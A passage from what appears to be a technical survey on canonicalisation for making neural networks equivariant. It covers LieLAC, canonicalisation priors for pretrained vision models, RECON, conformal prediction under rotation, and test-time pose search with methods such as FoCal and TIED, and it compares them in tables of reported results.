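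Burgers' equation has a five-dimensional group of such symmetries, which includes changes of scale and transformations that mix space and time, as well as shifts and boosts. The input and output transformations therefore differ more than in PACE-FNO. If canonicalisation changes the time coordinate, the predictor must return the solution at a different time and place, so LieLAC transforms the requested location and time along with the field. Shumaylov and colleagues pair it with DeepONet, a neural operator that takes the requested location and time as inputs. For Burgers' equation, they write the energy by hand, as a measure of how far the domain, the times and the mean of the initial field are from those in the training data.

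On Burgers flows transformed by these symmetries, LieLAC lowers DeepONet's relative error from 0.837 to 0.101, close to the 0.083 it achieves on familiar flows. On the heat equation, the error falls from 0.657 to 0.044, compared with 0.069 for DeepONet with augmentation. LieLAC needs no retraining in either case, but Shumaylov and colleagues report that the search makes predictions 5 to 30 times slower.

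Xu and colleagues later ran LieLAC with an FNO on their own one-dimensional Burgers test:

| Method | Relative error | Test time |
|---|---|---|
| PACE-FNO, no refinement | 0.0267 ± 0.0014 | 0.53 s |
| LieLAC with FNO | 0.0342 ± 0.0119 | 8.73 s |

The spread across runs is wide enough that the difference in accuracy means little. The speeds differ by a factor of about 16, though the two timings follow slightly different protocols. A learned estimator does its search once, during training, while LieLAC searches again for every field.

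On handwritten digits the search is more accurate. The affNIST dataset distorts digits by random combinations of shift, rotation, scaling and shear, and homNIST distorts them as a change of viewpoint would. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, each method first brings the digit into a standard frame, and a classifier then names it:

| Method | affNIST accuracy | homNIST accuracy | Time per affNIST image |
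|---|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 37.7% | 89.4% | 0.07 ms |
| PACE-FNO | 90.0% | 97.2% | 0.20 ms |
| PACE-FNO with 20 refinement steps | 92.3% | 97.7% | 5.4 ms |
| LieLAC | 95.5% | 98.4% | 289 ms |

LieLAC tries 64 starting points for each image and takes 100 optimisation steps. On affNIST, it removes more than half of the errors left by the one-pass estimator but uses over a thousand times the computation. An affine distortion has six parameters, compared with one for a shift in one-dimensional Burgers, so a single estimate is more likely to be slightly wrong. Refinement adds more than two percentage points here, compared with almost nothing on one-dimensional Burgers. In their own affNIST test, with a different classifier, Shumaylov and colleagues report that LieLAC raised accuracy from 62.9 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 94.3 per cent for an equivariant network. Accuracy on undistorted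 digits fell slightly, from 98.5 to 97.9 per cent.

LieLAC can also go around a model that someone else has already trained. Shumaylov and colleagues tried this with Poseidon, a large model pretrained on many PDEs, which they had fine-tuned on the Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how two phases of a material separate. The symmetries in this test are shifts and rotations. The errors below are in units of 10⁻⁴:

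| Model | Familiar inputs | Transformed inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Poseidon | 6.93 | 75.76 |
| Poseidon with LieLAC | 16.69 | 29.19 |
| Poseidon with LieLAC, fine-tuned on canonical forms | 10.23 | 11.34 |
| Poseidon, fine-tuned with augmentation | 8.41 | 8.50 |

Adding LieLAC cuts Poseidon's error on transformed inputs by more than half but more than doubles it on familiar ones. The canonical forms are close to Poseidon's training data but don't quite match it, and Poseidon is accurate enough that this small mismatch noticeably raises its error. Fine-tuning on canonical forms from just 100 trajectories removes most of the gap in error between familiar and transformed inputs. Fine-tuning with augmentation still gives lower errors on both, and it needs no search at prediction time.

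## Rotated photographs and pretrained vision models

Adding LieLAC to Poseidon raised the error on familiar flows because the canonical forms did not quite match Poseidon's training data. This mismatch is much worse for photographs. People usually take photographs the right way up, so a model trained on them works best on upright images, but a canonicaliser may rotate images to some other orientation. Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* when they put canonicalisers in front of existing vision models to make them equivariant to rotation. Later work on images often builds on their solution or uses it as a baseline.

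### How an exact canonicaliser can turn every image upside down

Suppose that a canonicaliser c is equivariant, and let h be any fixed member of the group. Then the rule c′(x) = c(x)h is equivariant too:

c′(g · x) = c(g · x)h = g c(x)h = g c′(x)

But the canonical form changes. If it was z under c, it is now

c′(x)⁻¹ · x = h⁻¹ c(x)⁻¹ · x = h⁻¹ · z

If c turns every photograph upright and h is a half turn, c′ turns every photograph upside down. The canonicaliser c′ therefore creates the shift it should remove, even for upright photographs that the predictor could have handled without canonicalisation.

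The choice of h can also vary from image to image. Equivariance only links inputs on the same orbit, and photographs of two different cats lie on different orbits. An equivariant canonicaliser may therefore turn one cat upright and the other sideways.

### Two problems with joint training

A predictor trained from scratch with its canonicaliser can adapt to any canonical orientation. A pretrained predictor already works better on some orientations than others, and fine-tuning both parts on the task might steer the canonicaliser towards those orientations.

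Mondal and colleagues found that this hardly happens. They tested a canonicaliser that chooses among eight rotations, 45 degrees apart, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Before training, it left 11 per cent of the test images in their original orientation, about what would be expected by chance. After training, it left 23 per cent, with the rest spread across all the other orientations. They suggest that the fine-tuning dataset may be too small for the canonicaliser to learn a consistent orientation from the task loss alone.

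Joint training also causes unwanted augmentation. A canonicaliser with random initial weights returns random rotations, so the predictor starts its training on images in every orientation. This can help when the data contain all orientations, but it lowers accuracy on photographs that are nearly always upright. Mondal and colleagues measured the effect with ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. When they rotated the training images by at most 10 degrees, a pretrained ResNet50 classified 85.84 per cent of upright test images correctly. When they allowed rotations by any angle, accuracy was 80.21 per cent. The drop was larger for a ResNet50 trained from scratch, from 74.83 to 61.07 per cent.

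Freezing the predictor would prevent the unwanted augmentation. But the canonicaliser would still need a training signal, and computing the gradient of the task loss through a very large predictor takes a lot of compute. Mondal and colleagues therefore looked for a signal that does not involve the predictor.

### The canonicalisation prior

Their solution relies on the fine-tuning images already having the orientation that the predictor expects. The canonicaliser should therefore leave these images as they are. To turn this into a loss, let the canonicaliser give each rotation g a probability p(g | x), and let q(g) be the distribution that it should produce, called the *canonicalisation prior*. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far p is from q:

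KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(g) log q(g) − Σ q(g) log p(g | x)

The first sum does not depend on the canonicaliser. If q gives probability 1 to the "do nothing" rotation e, the first sum is zero and only one term of the second remains:

L_prior = −log p(e | x)

Training averages this penalty over the images. With eight rotations, the penalty is log 8 ≈ 2.08 if the canonicaliser gives them all equal probability, and about 0.11 if it gives e a probability of 0.9. For classification, Mondal and colleagues multiply the penalty by 100 and add it to the task loss.

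Equivariance prevents the canonicaliser from minimising this penalty by returning e ("do nothing") for every image, rotated or not, as an ordinary network could. If c(x) = e for an upright image, then c(g · x) = g for the same image rotated by g, so the canonicaliser learns to correct rotated photographs without training on any. It is a group convolutional network that applies each filter in all eight orientations, so rotating the image by 45 degrees shifts the network's eight output scores by one place.

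With the prior, the canonicaliser leaves 76 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images in their original orientation, up from 23 per cent without it. Mondal and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the canonicaliser's small size.

For continuous rotations, the same derivation gives a penalty that is smallest when the estimated rotation matrix is the identity. This penalty worked well on point clouds but not on images. The predicted angles for CIFAR-10 averaged about −0.5 degrees, close to the target of zero, but their standard deviation was 80 degrees, compared with 104 for uniformly random angles. The image experiments therefore use only discrete rotations.

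### Results on CIFAR-100

Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet50 in five ways. They tested each version on the original images and on a larger set that contains every image in all eight orientations:

| Fine-tuning method | Original accuracy (%) | Average over eight rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.84 | 44.86 |
| Augmentation with all angles | 80.21 | 74.12 |
| Augmentation with the eight rotations | 83.00 | 79.72 |
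| Canonicaliser without the prior | 78.50 | 77.52 |
| Canonicaliser with the prior | 83.44 | 82.09 |

The average for plain fine-tuning includes the upright images. On the other seven orientations alone, its accuracy is about 39 per cent.

Without the prior, the canonicaliser makes accuracy almost equal across rotations, but seven points below plain fine-tuning on upright images. The prior recovers about five of those points. The remaining gap between 83.44 and 82.09 arises because rotating a grid of pixels by 45 degrees slightly changes the image.

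The fairest comparison is with augmentation that uses the same eight rotations. The canonicaliser is 2.4 points better on average over the rotations and slightly better on the original images. With a vision transformer (ViT) as the predictor, its lead on rotated images grows to 3.5 points. But on STL-10, another set of photographs, ResNet50 does about equally well on rotated images with either method (96.37 per cent with the canonicaliser and 96.31 with augmentation), and augmentation is better on the originals (98.31 against 97.01). Canonicalisation is therefore not always the better choice when someone can fine-tune the predictor on rotated images.

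### Segmentation with frozen models

Fine-tuning is much less attractive for the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which has 641 million parameters. SAM outlines the objects in an image. Mondal and colleagues froze SAM and an older segmentation model, Mask R-CNN, and trained only a canonicaliser, using the prior loss on photographs from the COCO dataset. The canonicaliser chooses among four rotations, 90 degrees apart, and frame restoration turns the predicted outlines back to fit the original photograph. The table gives the mean average precision (mAP), which measures how well the outlines match the true ones on a scale up to 100:

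| Canonicaliser | Mask R-CNN, original | Mask R-CNN, four rotations | SAM, original | SAM, four rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.57 | 27.67 | 62.34 | 58.78 |
| Small (0.2 million parameters) | 35.77 | 35.77 | 59.28 | 59.28 |
| Larger (1.9 million parameters) | 44.51 | 44.50 | 62.13 | 62.13 |

Both canonicalisers make the scores practically equal across rotations, because turning an image by 90 degrees only rearranges its pixels. But the small canonicaliser lowers Mask R-CNN's score on ordinary photographs by almost ten points, because it turns many of them away from upright. Kaba and colleagues found that even a canonicaliser with untrained weights could work well, but they trained the predictor with the canonicaliser in place. When the predictor is frozen, the canonicaliser has to detect which way up a photograph is, which requires having learned something about what photographs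 contain.

For SAM, the larger canonicaliser adds 0.3 per cent to the parameter count and 7.3 per cent to the running time. It raises SAM's score by 3.4 points on average over the rotations and lowers it by 0.2 on the original photographs. SAM had less room to improve than Mask R-CNN because it already handles rotation fairly well. The test was also easier for SAM because it received each object's true bounding box as a prompt.

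### Canonicalisers without equivariant layers

If the canonicaliser needs to understand photographs, a pretrained network would be a good starting point, but most pretrained networks are not equivariant. Panigrahi and Mondal (2024), in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance*, get around this by returning to the optimisation approach of Kaba and colleagues. With only four rotations to consider, they can try them all:

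1. They rotate the image into all four orientations.
2. An ordinary pretrained network converts each copy into a list of 128 numbers.
3. The dot product of each list with a fixed random vector gives that copy a score.
4. The copy with the highest score becomes the canonical form.

Rotating the input only changes the order of the four copies, so the same copy still gets the highest score. During training, the canonicalisation prior raises the upright copy's score above those of the others. An additional loss makes the four lists less similar, so that different orientations do not get the same score.

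On CIFAR-10 with ResNet50, this method reaches 97.16 per cent both on the original images and on average over the four rotations. The equivariant canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues reaches about 96.2 per cent on both. Plain fine-tuning reaches 97.33 per cent on the original images but averages only 69.72 per cent over the rotations. With a frozen Mask R-CNN, this method scores 48.01 on both test sets, close to the 48.19 that Mask R-CNN alone scores on upright photographs. The canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues scores 46.80.

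The new canonicaliser is also faster, even though it processes every image four times. It adds 7.1 per cent to Mask R-CNN's running time, compared with 13.7 per cent for the equivariant one. Panigrahi and Mondal attribute part of the accuracy gain to the pretrained weights, so the comparison does not show that searching is inherently better than using equivariant layers. The number of passes grows with the number of rotations, so the method best suits small groups.

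### RECON: learning the usual orientation

The canonicalisation prior assumes that all training images are upright. *RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from unlabelled data in which each kind of object appears in a range of orientations, and estimates the centre of that range.

RECON builds on an autoencoder that represents an image x by a code and a pose. The code describes the object and stays the same when the image rotates. The pose ψ(x) is the rotation that takes the autoencoder's standard version of the object to the image. The orientation of this standard version is arbitrary because it depends on the random initial weights and the course of training, so a 7 might come out upside down and a 5 sideways.

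Suppose that the images of one kind of object are rotated copies g · γ of a natural pose γ, and that the rotations g average out to "do nothing". Because ψ is equivariant,

ψ(g · γ) = g ψ(γ) = gΓ

where Γ = ψ(γ) is the same for all these images. The average of their poses is therefore Γ, and multiplying each pose by Γ⁻¹ on the right leaves the true rotation g. This is the same freedom as the h above, which RECON uses to correct the canonical form.

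For example, if 7s are each rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and the standard version is upside down, the poses run from 150 to 210 degrees and average 180. A 7 with a pose of 170 degrees is 10 degrees short of that average, so RECON turns it by 10 degrees to make it upright.

To find images of the same kind without labels, RECON looks up the ten training images with the most similar codes. It averages their poses using the *Fréchet mean*, the rotation with the smallest average squared distance to all of them. If half the images are upright and half upside down, the mean lies sideways, so Urbano and colleagues also propose a robust version that ignores distant poses and settles on one of the two groups. A second network learns to predict Γ for new images. It is invariant to rotation, so the corrected canonicaliser stays equivariant.

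Urbano and colleagues trained classifiers on data in a standard orientation, froze them and tested them on rotated data. FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and the third dataset contains three-dimensional molecules. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Canonicalisation | MNIST digits | FashionMNIST | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.11 | 57.14 | 52.40 |
| Autoencoder's arbitrary orientation | 13.60 | 11.55 | 30.80 |
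| Canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues | 94.52 | 79.44 | 52.96 |
| RECON | 90.96 | 81.96 | 55.92 |
| Perfect (undoes the true rotation) | 98.14 | 91.11 | 96.40 |

The second row shows how much misalignment can reduce accuracy. Both image datasets have ten classes, so guessing would be right about 10 per cent of the time. When the canonicaliser puts images into arbitrary orientations, the classifier does barely better than guessing and far worse than with no canonicaliser. Correcting the offset raises accuracy on digits from 13.60 to 90.96 per cent.

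RECON and the canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues each do best on one image dataset. RECON does not use class labels, but its autoencoder was trained on images of digits and clothes rotated over the same ranges as the test images, which gave it useful information about the shift. On molecules, neither method comes close to perfect canonicalisation.

Urbano and colleagues also report that RECON gives 6s and 9s separate upright poses, whereas the plain autoencoder maps both to the same standard version. This can only work if the two digits differ in more than orientation, because the network that predicts Γ is invariant and must produce the same output for a 6 and for a 9 that is that same 6 upside down.

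Photographs are harder for RECON because it models a rotation as turning the whole image. In a street scene, the car may be the object of interest, but the background and other objects make it hard to match that car with cars in other photographs. Urbano and colleagues suggest estimating the pose of each object separately.

### Prediction sets for rotated images

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about a particular image, so some applications need a measure of uncertainty. *Conformal prediction* returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. It uses a calibration set of labelled images held out from training. Each calibration image gets a score that is high when the classifier gives the true label a low probability, for example one minus that probability. The method picks a threshold that about 95 per cent of these scores do not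 exceed. For a new image, the prediction set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning that the joint probability of the calibration and test examples does not depend on their order. A new image's score is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it stays within the threshold at least 95 per cent of the time. Upright calibration images and rotated test images are not exchangeable, because the classifier tends to give the rotated ones higher scores. *CP²* (van der Linden, Timans and Bekkers, 2025) therefore puts a canonicaliser in front of the frozen classifier, so that images reach it in the same orientation during calibration and testing. The canonicaliser is trained with the prior loss alone.

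Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100 and rotates both the calibration and the test images by random multiples of 45 degrees. The two sets are then exchangeable even without a canonicaliser, and the sets contain the true label about 95 per cent of the time for every classifier below. What changes is how many of the 100 labels they contain:

| Classifier | Accuracy, rotated (%) | Labels per set, upright | Labels per set, rotated |
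|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ResNet50 | 33.68 | 6.2 | 61.4 |
| With eight-rotation augmentation | 60.82 | 10.8 | 11.0 |
| With a four-rotation canonicaliser | 48.19 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| With an eight-rotation canonicaliser | 63.94 | 11.2 | 11.3 |

A set of 61 labels is valid but nearly useless. The eight-rotation canonicaliser reduces it to about 11, but on upright images it nearly doubles the size of the sets, partly because it sometimes turns an image the wrong way. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, it chose the right rotation 87 per cent of the time. Augmentation gives sets of about the same size but requires training all 23.7 million parameters of the classifier, compared with 2 million for the canonicaliser.

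The guarantee can fail when the test images have rotations that the calibration images lack. Van der Linden and colleagues calibrated on four or eight fixed rotations of CIFAR-10 images, then tested on a growing range of angles in between. As the range widened, the share of sets containing the true label fell below the target. Giving more weight to calibration images with similar estimated rotations delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and it made the sets larger. The canonicaliser can only choose from a fixed list of rotations, so it cannot make an image at 20 degrees exactly upright.

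The estimated rotations can also help when prediction sets contain the correct class 90 per cent of the time on average but much less often for some classes. Van der Linden and colleagues rotated CIFAR-10 images by an angle that depended on their class, then calculated a separate threshold for each estimated rotation. This made the sets more equally reliable across classes without using class labels to group the images. The method would not help if every class had the same mix of orientations.

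### Objects that change size separately

A rotation turns the whole photograph, but when a dog comes closer to the camera, only the dog changes size and the background stays the same. Such local changes of scale do not form a group, because they are not always reversible. As the dog gets larger in the image, it hides part of the background, and shrinking it again does not restore that part.

*Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer* (Rahman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) approximates these changes with smooth stretching. In one dimension, a continuous and strictly increasing function l from [0, 1] onto itself moves the point x to l(x). Parts of the image where l has slope 2 double in size, and parts where it has slope 0.5 shrink by half. Every such function has an inverse, and applying two in succession gives another, so they form a group. For images, the paper describes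 the stretching by the positions of points on a grid.

The canonicaliser must now estimate many numbers instead of one angle. Minimising an energy by gradient descent would be slow, so Rahman and colleagues use a *deep equilibrium model*. Gradient descent repeats the step

Φ → Φ − ∇E(Φ)

where Φ holds the grid positions, and it stops when the gradient is zero and the step no longer changes Φ. A deep equilibrium model replaces this step with a small learned network and repeats it until the result stops changing. In a test with batches of ten images, training took 5.75 gigabytes of memory, compared with 43.3 for a canonicaliser that optimises an energy, and less than half the time per step.

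They also move canonicalisation inside the predictor. Before selected layers, a canonicaliser removes the estimated stretching from the features, the intermediate values that the network computes at each position. Segmentation output must match the positions of the objects, so the method restores the stretching after the layer, a step that classification does not need.

The first test uses images of three handwritten digits, each with its own size, and the task is to read the whole number. With a Swin transformer as the predictor, accuracy is 94.26 per cent with augmentation, 95.67 per cent with an ordinary canonicaliser on the input image and 96.91 per cent with the new method. When the digits change size, the average squared change in the output is 0.054 with augmentation and 0.021 with the new method, so the output is more consistent but not exactly invariant.

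For a more realistic test, Rahman and colleagues cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the background and pasted the object back at 0.7 to 1.3 times its original size. They fine-tuned each model on 10,000 such images:

| Swin transformer | Rescaled objects (%) | Unmodified photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 77.94 | 79.55 |
| Canonicaliser on the input image | 74.67 | 76.04 |
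| Canonicalisers inside the network | 78.32 | 79.86 |

Stretching the input image lowers accuracy by more than three points, even on unmodified photographs. This looks like misalignment again, since few of the photographs used in pretraining were distorted this way. Canonicalising the features avoids this drop, and it also gives slightly better results than standard fine-tuning for the three other transformers that Rahman and colleagues tested.

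The improvement on ImageNet is small, and Rahman and colleagues do not report how much it varies between training runs. The inconsistency between sizes barely falls, from 0.0893 to 0.0882, so greater scale consistency probably explains little of the gain in accuracy. The canonicalisers also take up a noticeable share of the running time. In DINOv2, another vision transformer, they account for 0.16 of the 0.66 seconds needed to process a batch of 128 images.

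## Searching for the right frame at test time

The image canonicalisers in the previous section all need training, usually on images like those they will later process. Someone who has only a trained classifier can instead search for the transformation that makes each new input look most like the classifier's training data, as LieLAC does for fluid flows. Since 2024, several groups have applied this idea to images, using different methods to score candidate transformations and search through them.

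### Why a typical pose can be the wrong one

As in the optimisation approach of Kaba and colleagues, the search looks for the transformation with the lowest energy,

g* = argmin E(g⁻¹ · x)

and passes (g*)⁻¹ · x to the classifier. Even if every input on an orbit leads to the same canonical form, the classifier may work badly on that form.

*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng et al., 2025) lists three conditions for high accuracy. At least one version of the input must resemble the training data, such versions must have lower energy than the others, and the classifier must be most accurate on them.

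Even then, the search can choose a wrong pose that looks typical. An upside-down 6 resembles the 9s in the training data, so it may have as low an energy as the same digit upright. The right pose should also score low, because the training data contain many images like it. Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, therefore call a low score necessary but not sufficient for the right pose.

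In *Tilt your Head*, Schmidt and Stober (2024) found that a classifier trained on upright clothes became more confident again when they turned the pictures by 90 degrees, which they attribute to its detectors for horizontal edges. Confidence also rose when they shrank images until the object almost disappeared. A rotated 5 can share many features with a 9. They left 9s out of their digit experiments because a half turn makes 6s and 9s overlap.

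Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* that the energy only has to rank different versions of the same input. A blurred photograph may score worse than a sharp one in every orientation, but this doesn't affect which orientation of the blurred photograph scores best.

### Inverse transformation search

Schmidt and Stober take the energy from the classifier itself. Before a classifier outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score f_y(x), called a *logit*, for each class y. The energy combines them:

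E(x) = −log Σ exp f_y(x)

The energy is low when at least one logit is high. Suppose one version of an input gives logits of 8, 1 and 0 for three classes. Its energy is about −8.0. If another version gives logits of 3, 2.5 and 2, its energy is about −3.7, so the search would choose the first version.

Inverse Transformation Search (ITS) corrects rotation, scaling and shear one after another. It rotates the image to 17 angles and keeps the best few, with at most one for each predicted class. Without this limit, the search could keep only rotations of a tilted 5 that are misclassified as 9. It then tries 17 scalings of each image kept, selects the best few again, and tries 17 shears of each. With two images kept at each step, this takes 17 + 34 + 34 = 85 candidate images, compared with 4,913 for every combination. The search is approximate because shearing an image and then rotating it gives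 a different result from rotating it first.

To avoid misleading minima, ITS averages the energy over several runs with random parts of the network switched off, and smooths it over neighbouring transformations. It then scores candidates by the curvature of the smoothed energy instead of its value. This makes the search less likely to choose rotations or scalings at the edge of the allowed range.

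ITS raised the accuracy of a small convolutional network from 50.2 to 89.8 per cent on digits with random rotation, scaling and shear. Accuracy rose from 32.0 to 67.1 per cent on traffic signs, but only from 25.9 to 38.5 per cent on clothes. A spatial transformer trained on the same untransformed digits reached 49.8 per cent, no better than the plain network, because its training data contained almost no rotations. In a separate test on rotated digits, an equivariant network beat ITS at most angles.

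### Scores from foundation models

A small classifier may be a poor judge of how typical an image looks. FoCal, the method of Singhal and colleagues, uses much larger models that have seen huge numbers of photographs. It combines two energies:

- CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The CLIP energy compares the image with the names of the possible classes and is low when one of them matches strongly.
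- Stable Diffusion is an image generator that learned to remove noise from images. The diffusion energy adds noise to the candidate, asks the generator to predict that noise, and measures the average squared error. The generator predicts noise better on images that look like its training data.

The CLIP and diffusion energies complement each other. When choosing among rotations, FoCal picked the correct one 68.9 per cent of the time with the CLIP energy alone, 82.7 per cent with the diffusion energy alone, and 89.5 per cent with both.

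With eight rotations, FoCal can try them all. For continuous transformations such as changes of colour, it uses *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the energies measured so far to choose which transformation to try next. This usually takes 50 to 100 evaluations.

Singhal and colleagues tested FoCal on ImageNet photographs with three classifiers, none of which they retrained. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on upright photographs, then on photographs turned by a random multiple of 45 degrees:

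| Canonicaliser | ResNet50 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 / 50.1 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 77.1 / 67.0 |
| Canonicaliser of Mondal and colleagues | 63.1 / 59.2 | 63.7 / 60.5 | 72.1 / 69.6 |
| FoCal | 66.3 / 63.5 | 73.6 / 71.9 | 75.2 / 73.9 |
| Perfect (knows the true rotation) | 75.2 / 71.5 | 80.4 / 78.1 | 77.1 / 75.3 |

The canonicalisers in the second row were trained on smaller datasets, mainly STL-10, so the comparison shows how well they generalise to new photographs. FoCal does better without any training on the task. On the datasets for which Mondal and colleagues did train their canonicalisers, FoCal leads by 0.4 to 2.2 points on rotated images.

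FoCal can also change the viewpoint. A generative model called TRELLIS builds a three-dimensional object from a single picture, and FoCal scores views of it from all sides. In tests on computer models of objects, accuracy on the least favourable viewpoints rose from 12 to 62 per cent. This does not guarantee invariance, because a picture of an object's front does not show its back, so TRELLIS has to invent it.

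The results on real videos need more caution. Singhal and colleagues selected frames where the classifier gave the true label a probability below 0.3, and accuracy on these frames rose from 5.7 to 49.5 per cent. But rotating the frames at random raised it to 38.8 per cent, and rendering TRELLIS's 3D model of the object from one fixed angle raised it to 45.9, so the energy accounts for the last 3.6 points. Almost any change was likely to help, because the frames were chosen for the classifier's failures.

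When FoCal corrects colour, it finds a version of the image with typical lighting, which is not always the version with neutral colours. On a test of colour correction, it had a median error of 6.4 degrees, compared with 1.3 for a method designed for the task.

The main drawback is how much computation and time it takes. Singhal and colleagues estimate that classifying one image with eight rotations and five diffusion steps takes about 56 times as much computation as running CLIP once. Changing the viewpoint took 13.3 seconds per image.

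### Diffusion over transformations

The energy of a neural network usually has many small bumps and dips, so a search that follows its slope easily gets stuck. Kim and colleagues address this with a method called TIED. They treat the unknown transformation as random, with probability density

p(g | x) ∝ exp(−E(g⁻¹ · x)) · |det J|

The first factor is larger for transformations whose inverse gives a low-energy image. The second corrects for how much the inverse transformation expands or compresses the space of images, and equals 1 for an ideal rotation. If the input rotates, this distribution rotates with it, so a prediction based on a random draw from it is equivariant in distribution.

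Drawing from the distribution is difficult for the same reason as minimising the energy. TIED borrows its solution from diffusion models, but adds noise to the transformation instead of the pixels:

1. It starts from a random transformation with a high noise level. At this level, the density at each transformation is an average over many others around it, which smooths out the bumps.
2. It estimates which direction increases the smoothed density from the energies of a few randomly perturbed transformations. Ten or fewer are usually enough, and no extra network is needed.
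3. It takes a step in that direction, with some randomness, and lowers the noise level.
4. It repeats the last two steps until the noise is gone.

Every step applies a transformation from the group, so the result is always an exact transformation of the input. In practice, Kim and colleagues draw several samples and keep the one with the lowest energy, so TIED works as a search.

They compared it with earlier methods on affNIST, the set of affinely distorted digits from the section on fluid flows. Each method used two energies in turn, one from the classifier's logits and one from an autoencoder trained on clean digits to estimate how probable an image is. Without canonicalisation, the classifier was right 55.5 per cent of the time.

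| Search method | Accuracy with classifier energy (%) | Accuracy with autoencoder energy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ITS | 67.2 | 46.0 |
| FoCal's Bayesian optimisation | 67.0 | 86.4 |
| LieLAC | 73.8 | 94.4 |
| TIED | 82.6 | 97.0 |

TIED is the most accurate method with either energy. But LieLAC with the autoencoder energy beats TIED with the classifier energy by almost 12 points, so a good energy can matter more than a good search. The autoencoder energy does not help every method, since it lowers the accuracy of ITS below that of the classifier alone.

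TIED's lead is smaller elsewhere. On digits distorted by a change of viewpoint, TIED and LieLAC both reach 97.4 per cent with the autoencoder energy. On transformed Burgers flows, TIED's error is 0.178 and LieLAC's is 0.187, a difference within the variation between runs. On the heat equation, TIED's error is 0.043, compared with 0.066 for LieLAC and 0.690 for the network alone.

### Measuring distance to the training data

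The logit energy needs only the classifier, but classifiers can be very confident about inputs unlike anything in their training data. The autoencoder energy avoids this problem but requires training another network. Lindner and colleagues looked for a better score that needs no further training, and found many candidates in research on *out-of-distribution detection*. That field develops scores for recognising unfamiliar inputs, usually so that a system can reject them. Lindner and colleagues instead use the score as an energy and search for the transformation that makes the input look most familiar.

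They tested about twenty scores. Some use only the logits, and others first remove or limit unusual values inside the network. The most successful scores measure how far the input is from the training data.

These distances compare features from one of the classifier's inner layers. Before the search, the method runs the training images through the classifier once and stores their features. It then runs each candidate version of a new input through the same layers and compares the features in one of two ways:

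- A *nearest-neighbour distance* is the average distance to the k closest stored features. A per-class version compares the candidate only with training images of the class that the classifier predicts for it.
- A *prototype distance* first averages the stored features of each class and then measures the distance to one of these averages.

The distance can be the straight-line distance, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of features), or a mixture of the two.

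Suppose a layer has only two features, and two training images have the features (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). One rotation of a new image gives (0.96, 0.28). Its cosine distances from the training images are 0.040 and 0.064, so the nearest-neighbour distance with k = 2 is their average, 0.052. Another rotation gives (0, 1), with distances of 1 and 0.4 and an average of 0.7. The search therefore selects the first rotation. The prototype is (0.9, 0.3), and its cosine distances from the two candidates are about 0.001 and 0.68, so using the prototype leads to the same choice.

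Real features are much longer lists, which Lindner and colleagues compress to 1,024 numbers for digits and 4,096 for photographs. The method of compression affects accuracy, because a network's features record what is present at each position in the image. Averaging over all positions discards this layout and gave 57.8 per cent accuracy on rotated photographs, while keeping a coarse three-by-three grid of positions gave 60.7 per cent.

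The best score differed between datasets but was always a distance. Nearest-neighbour scores were best on digits, letters and point clouds, and a per-class prototype was best on sketches. They need more memory than the logit energy. Storing the digit features increases the model's size from 19 to about 230 megabytes. The extra time is modest, between 4 and 32 per cent for the basic nearest-neighbour scores and less than 5 per cent on photographs.

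A score that detects unfamiliar inputs well may still be poor at finding the right pose. When Lindner and colleagues tuned the settings of their scores for detection, the scores worked less well for canonicalisation. Detection compares the scores of different images with a fixed threshold, while canonicalisation works only if the lowest score on each orbit is at the right pose.

### Sixty evaluations per input

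Each input in these tests can have its own mixture of rotation, scaling and shear, so trying every combination would take too long. Lindner and colleagues compared nine search algorithms, allowing each at most 60 evaluations per input. Running the network once counts as one evaluation, or two if the run includes a gradient calculation.

*Random search* spreads its trials evenly over the range of transformations and keeps the best. *Random search with local refinement* then improves the best few by gradient descent. One setting takes 46 random samples and three gradient steps from each of the best two, for 46 + 2 × 3 × 2 = 58 evaluations. *Coordinate descent* works more like ITS and adjusts one parameter at a time. A weighted version uses more trials on the first parameter, which is usually the rotation. The other algorithms include gradient descent from several starting points and simulated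 annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse transformation to escape a local minimum.

The table shows five of the nine. Accuracy is an average over three energies: the logit energy, a nearest-neighbour distance and an energy learned from data. The score gap measures how well the search minimised the energy, from 0 for the best result of any search to 1 for the worst. The paper's headings for MNIST and its extension to letters, EMNIST, appear to be swapped, because the accuracies under each heading match the other dataset in all the paper's other results. This table switches the headings back.

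| Search | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST score gap | EMNIST accuracy (%) | EMNIST score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 85.6 | 0.42 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| ITS | 83.6 | 0.34 | 55.7 | 0.44 |
| Weighted coordinate descent, evenly spaced | 83.0 | 0.22 | 57.0 | 0.30 |
| Random search | 87.0 | 0.46 | 57.4 | 0.56 |
| Random search with refinement | 88.0 | 0.27 | 59.9 | 0.36 |

Random search with refinement is the most accurate method on both datasets and on point clouds, but weighted coordinate descent gets closest to the minimum energy. On MNIST, weighted coordinate descent has less than half the score gap of plain random search, yet its accuracy is four points lower, so a lower energy does not always mean a better pose.

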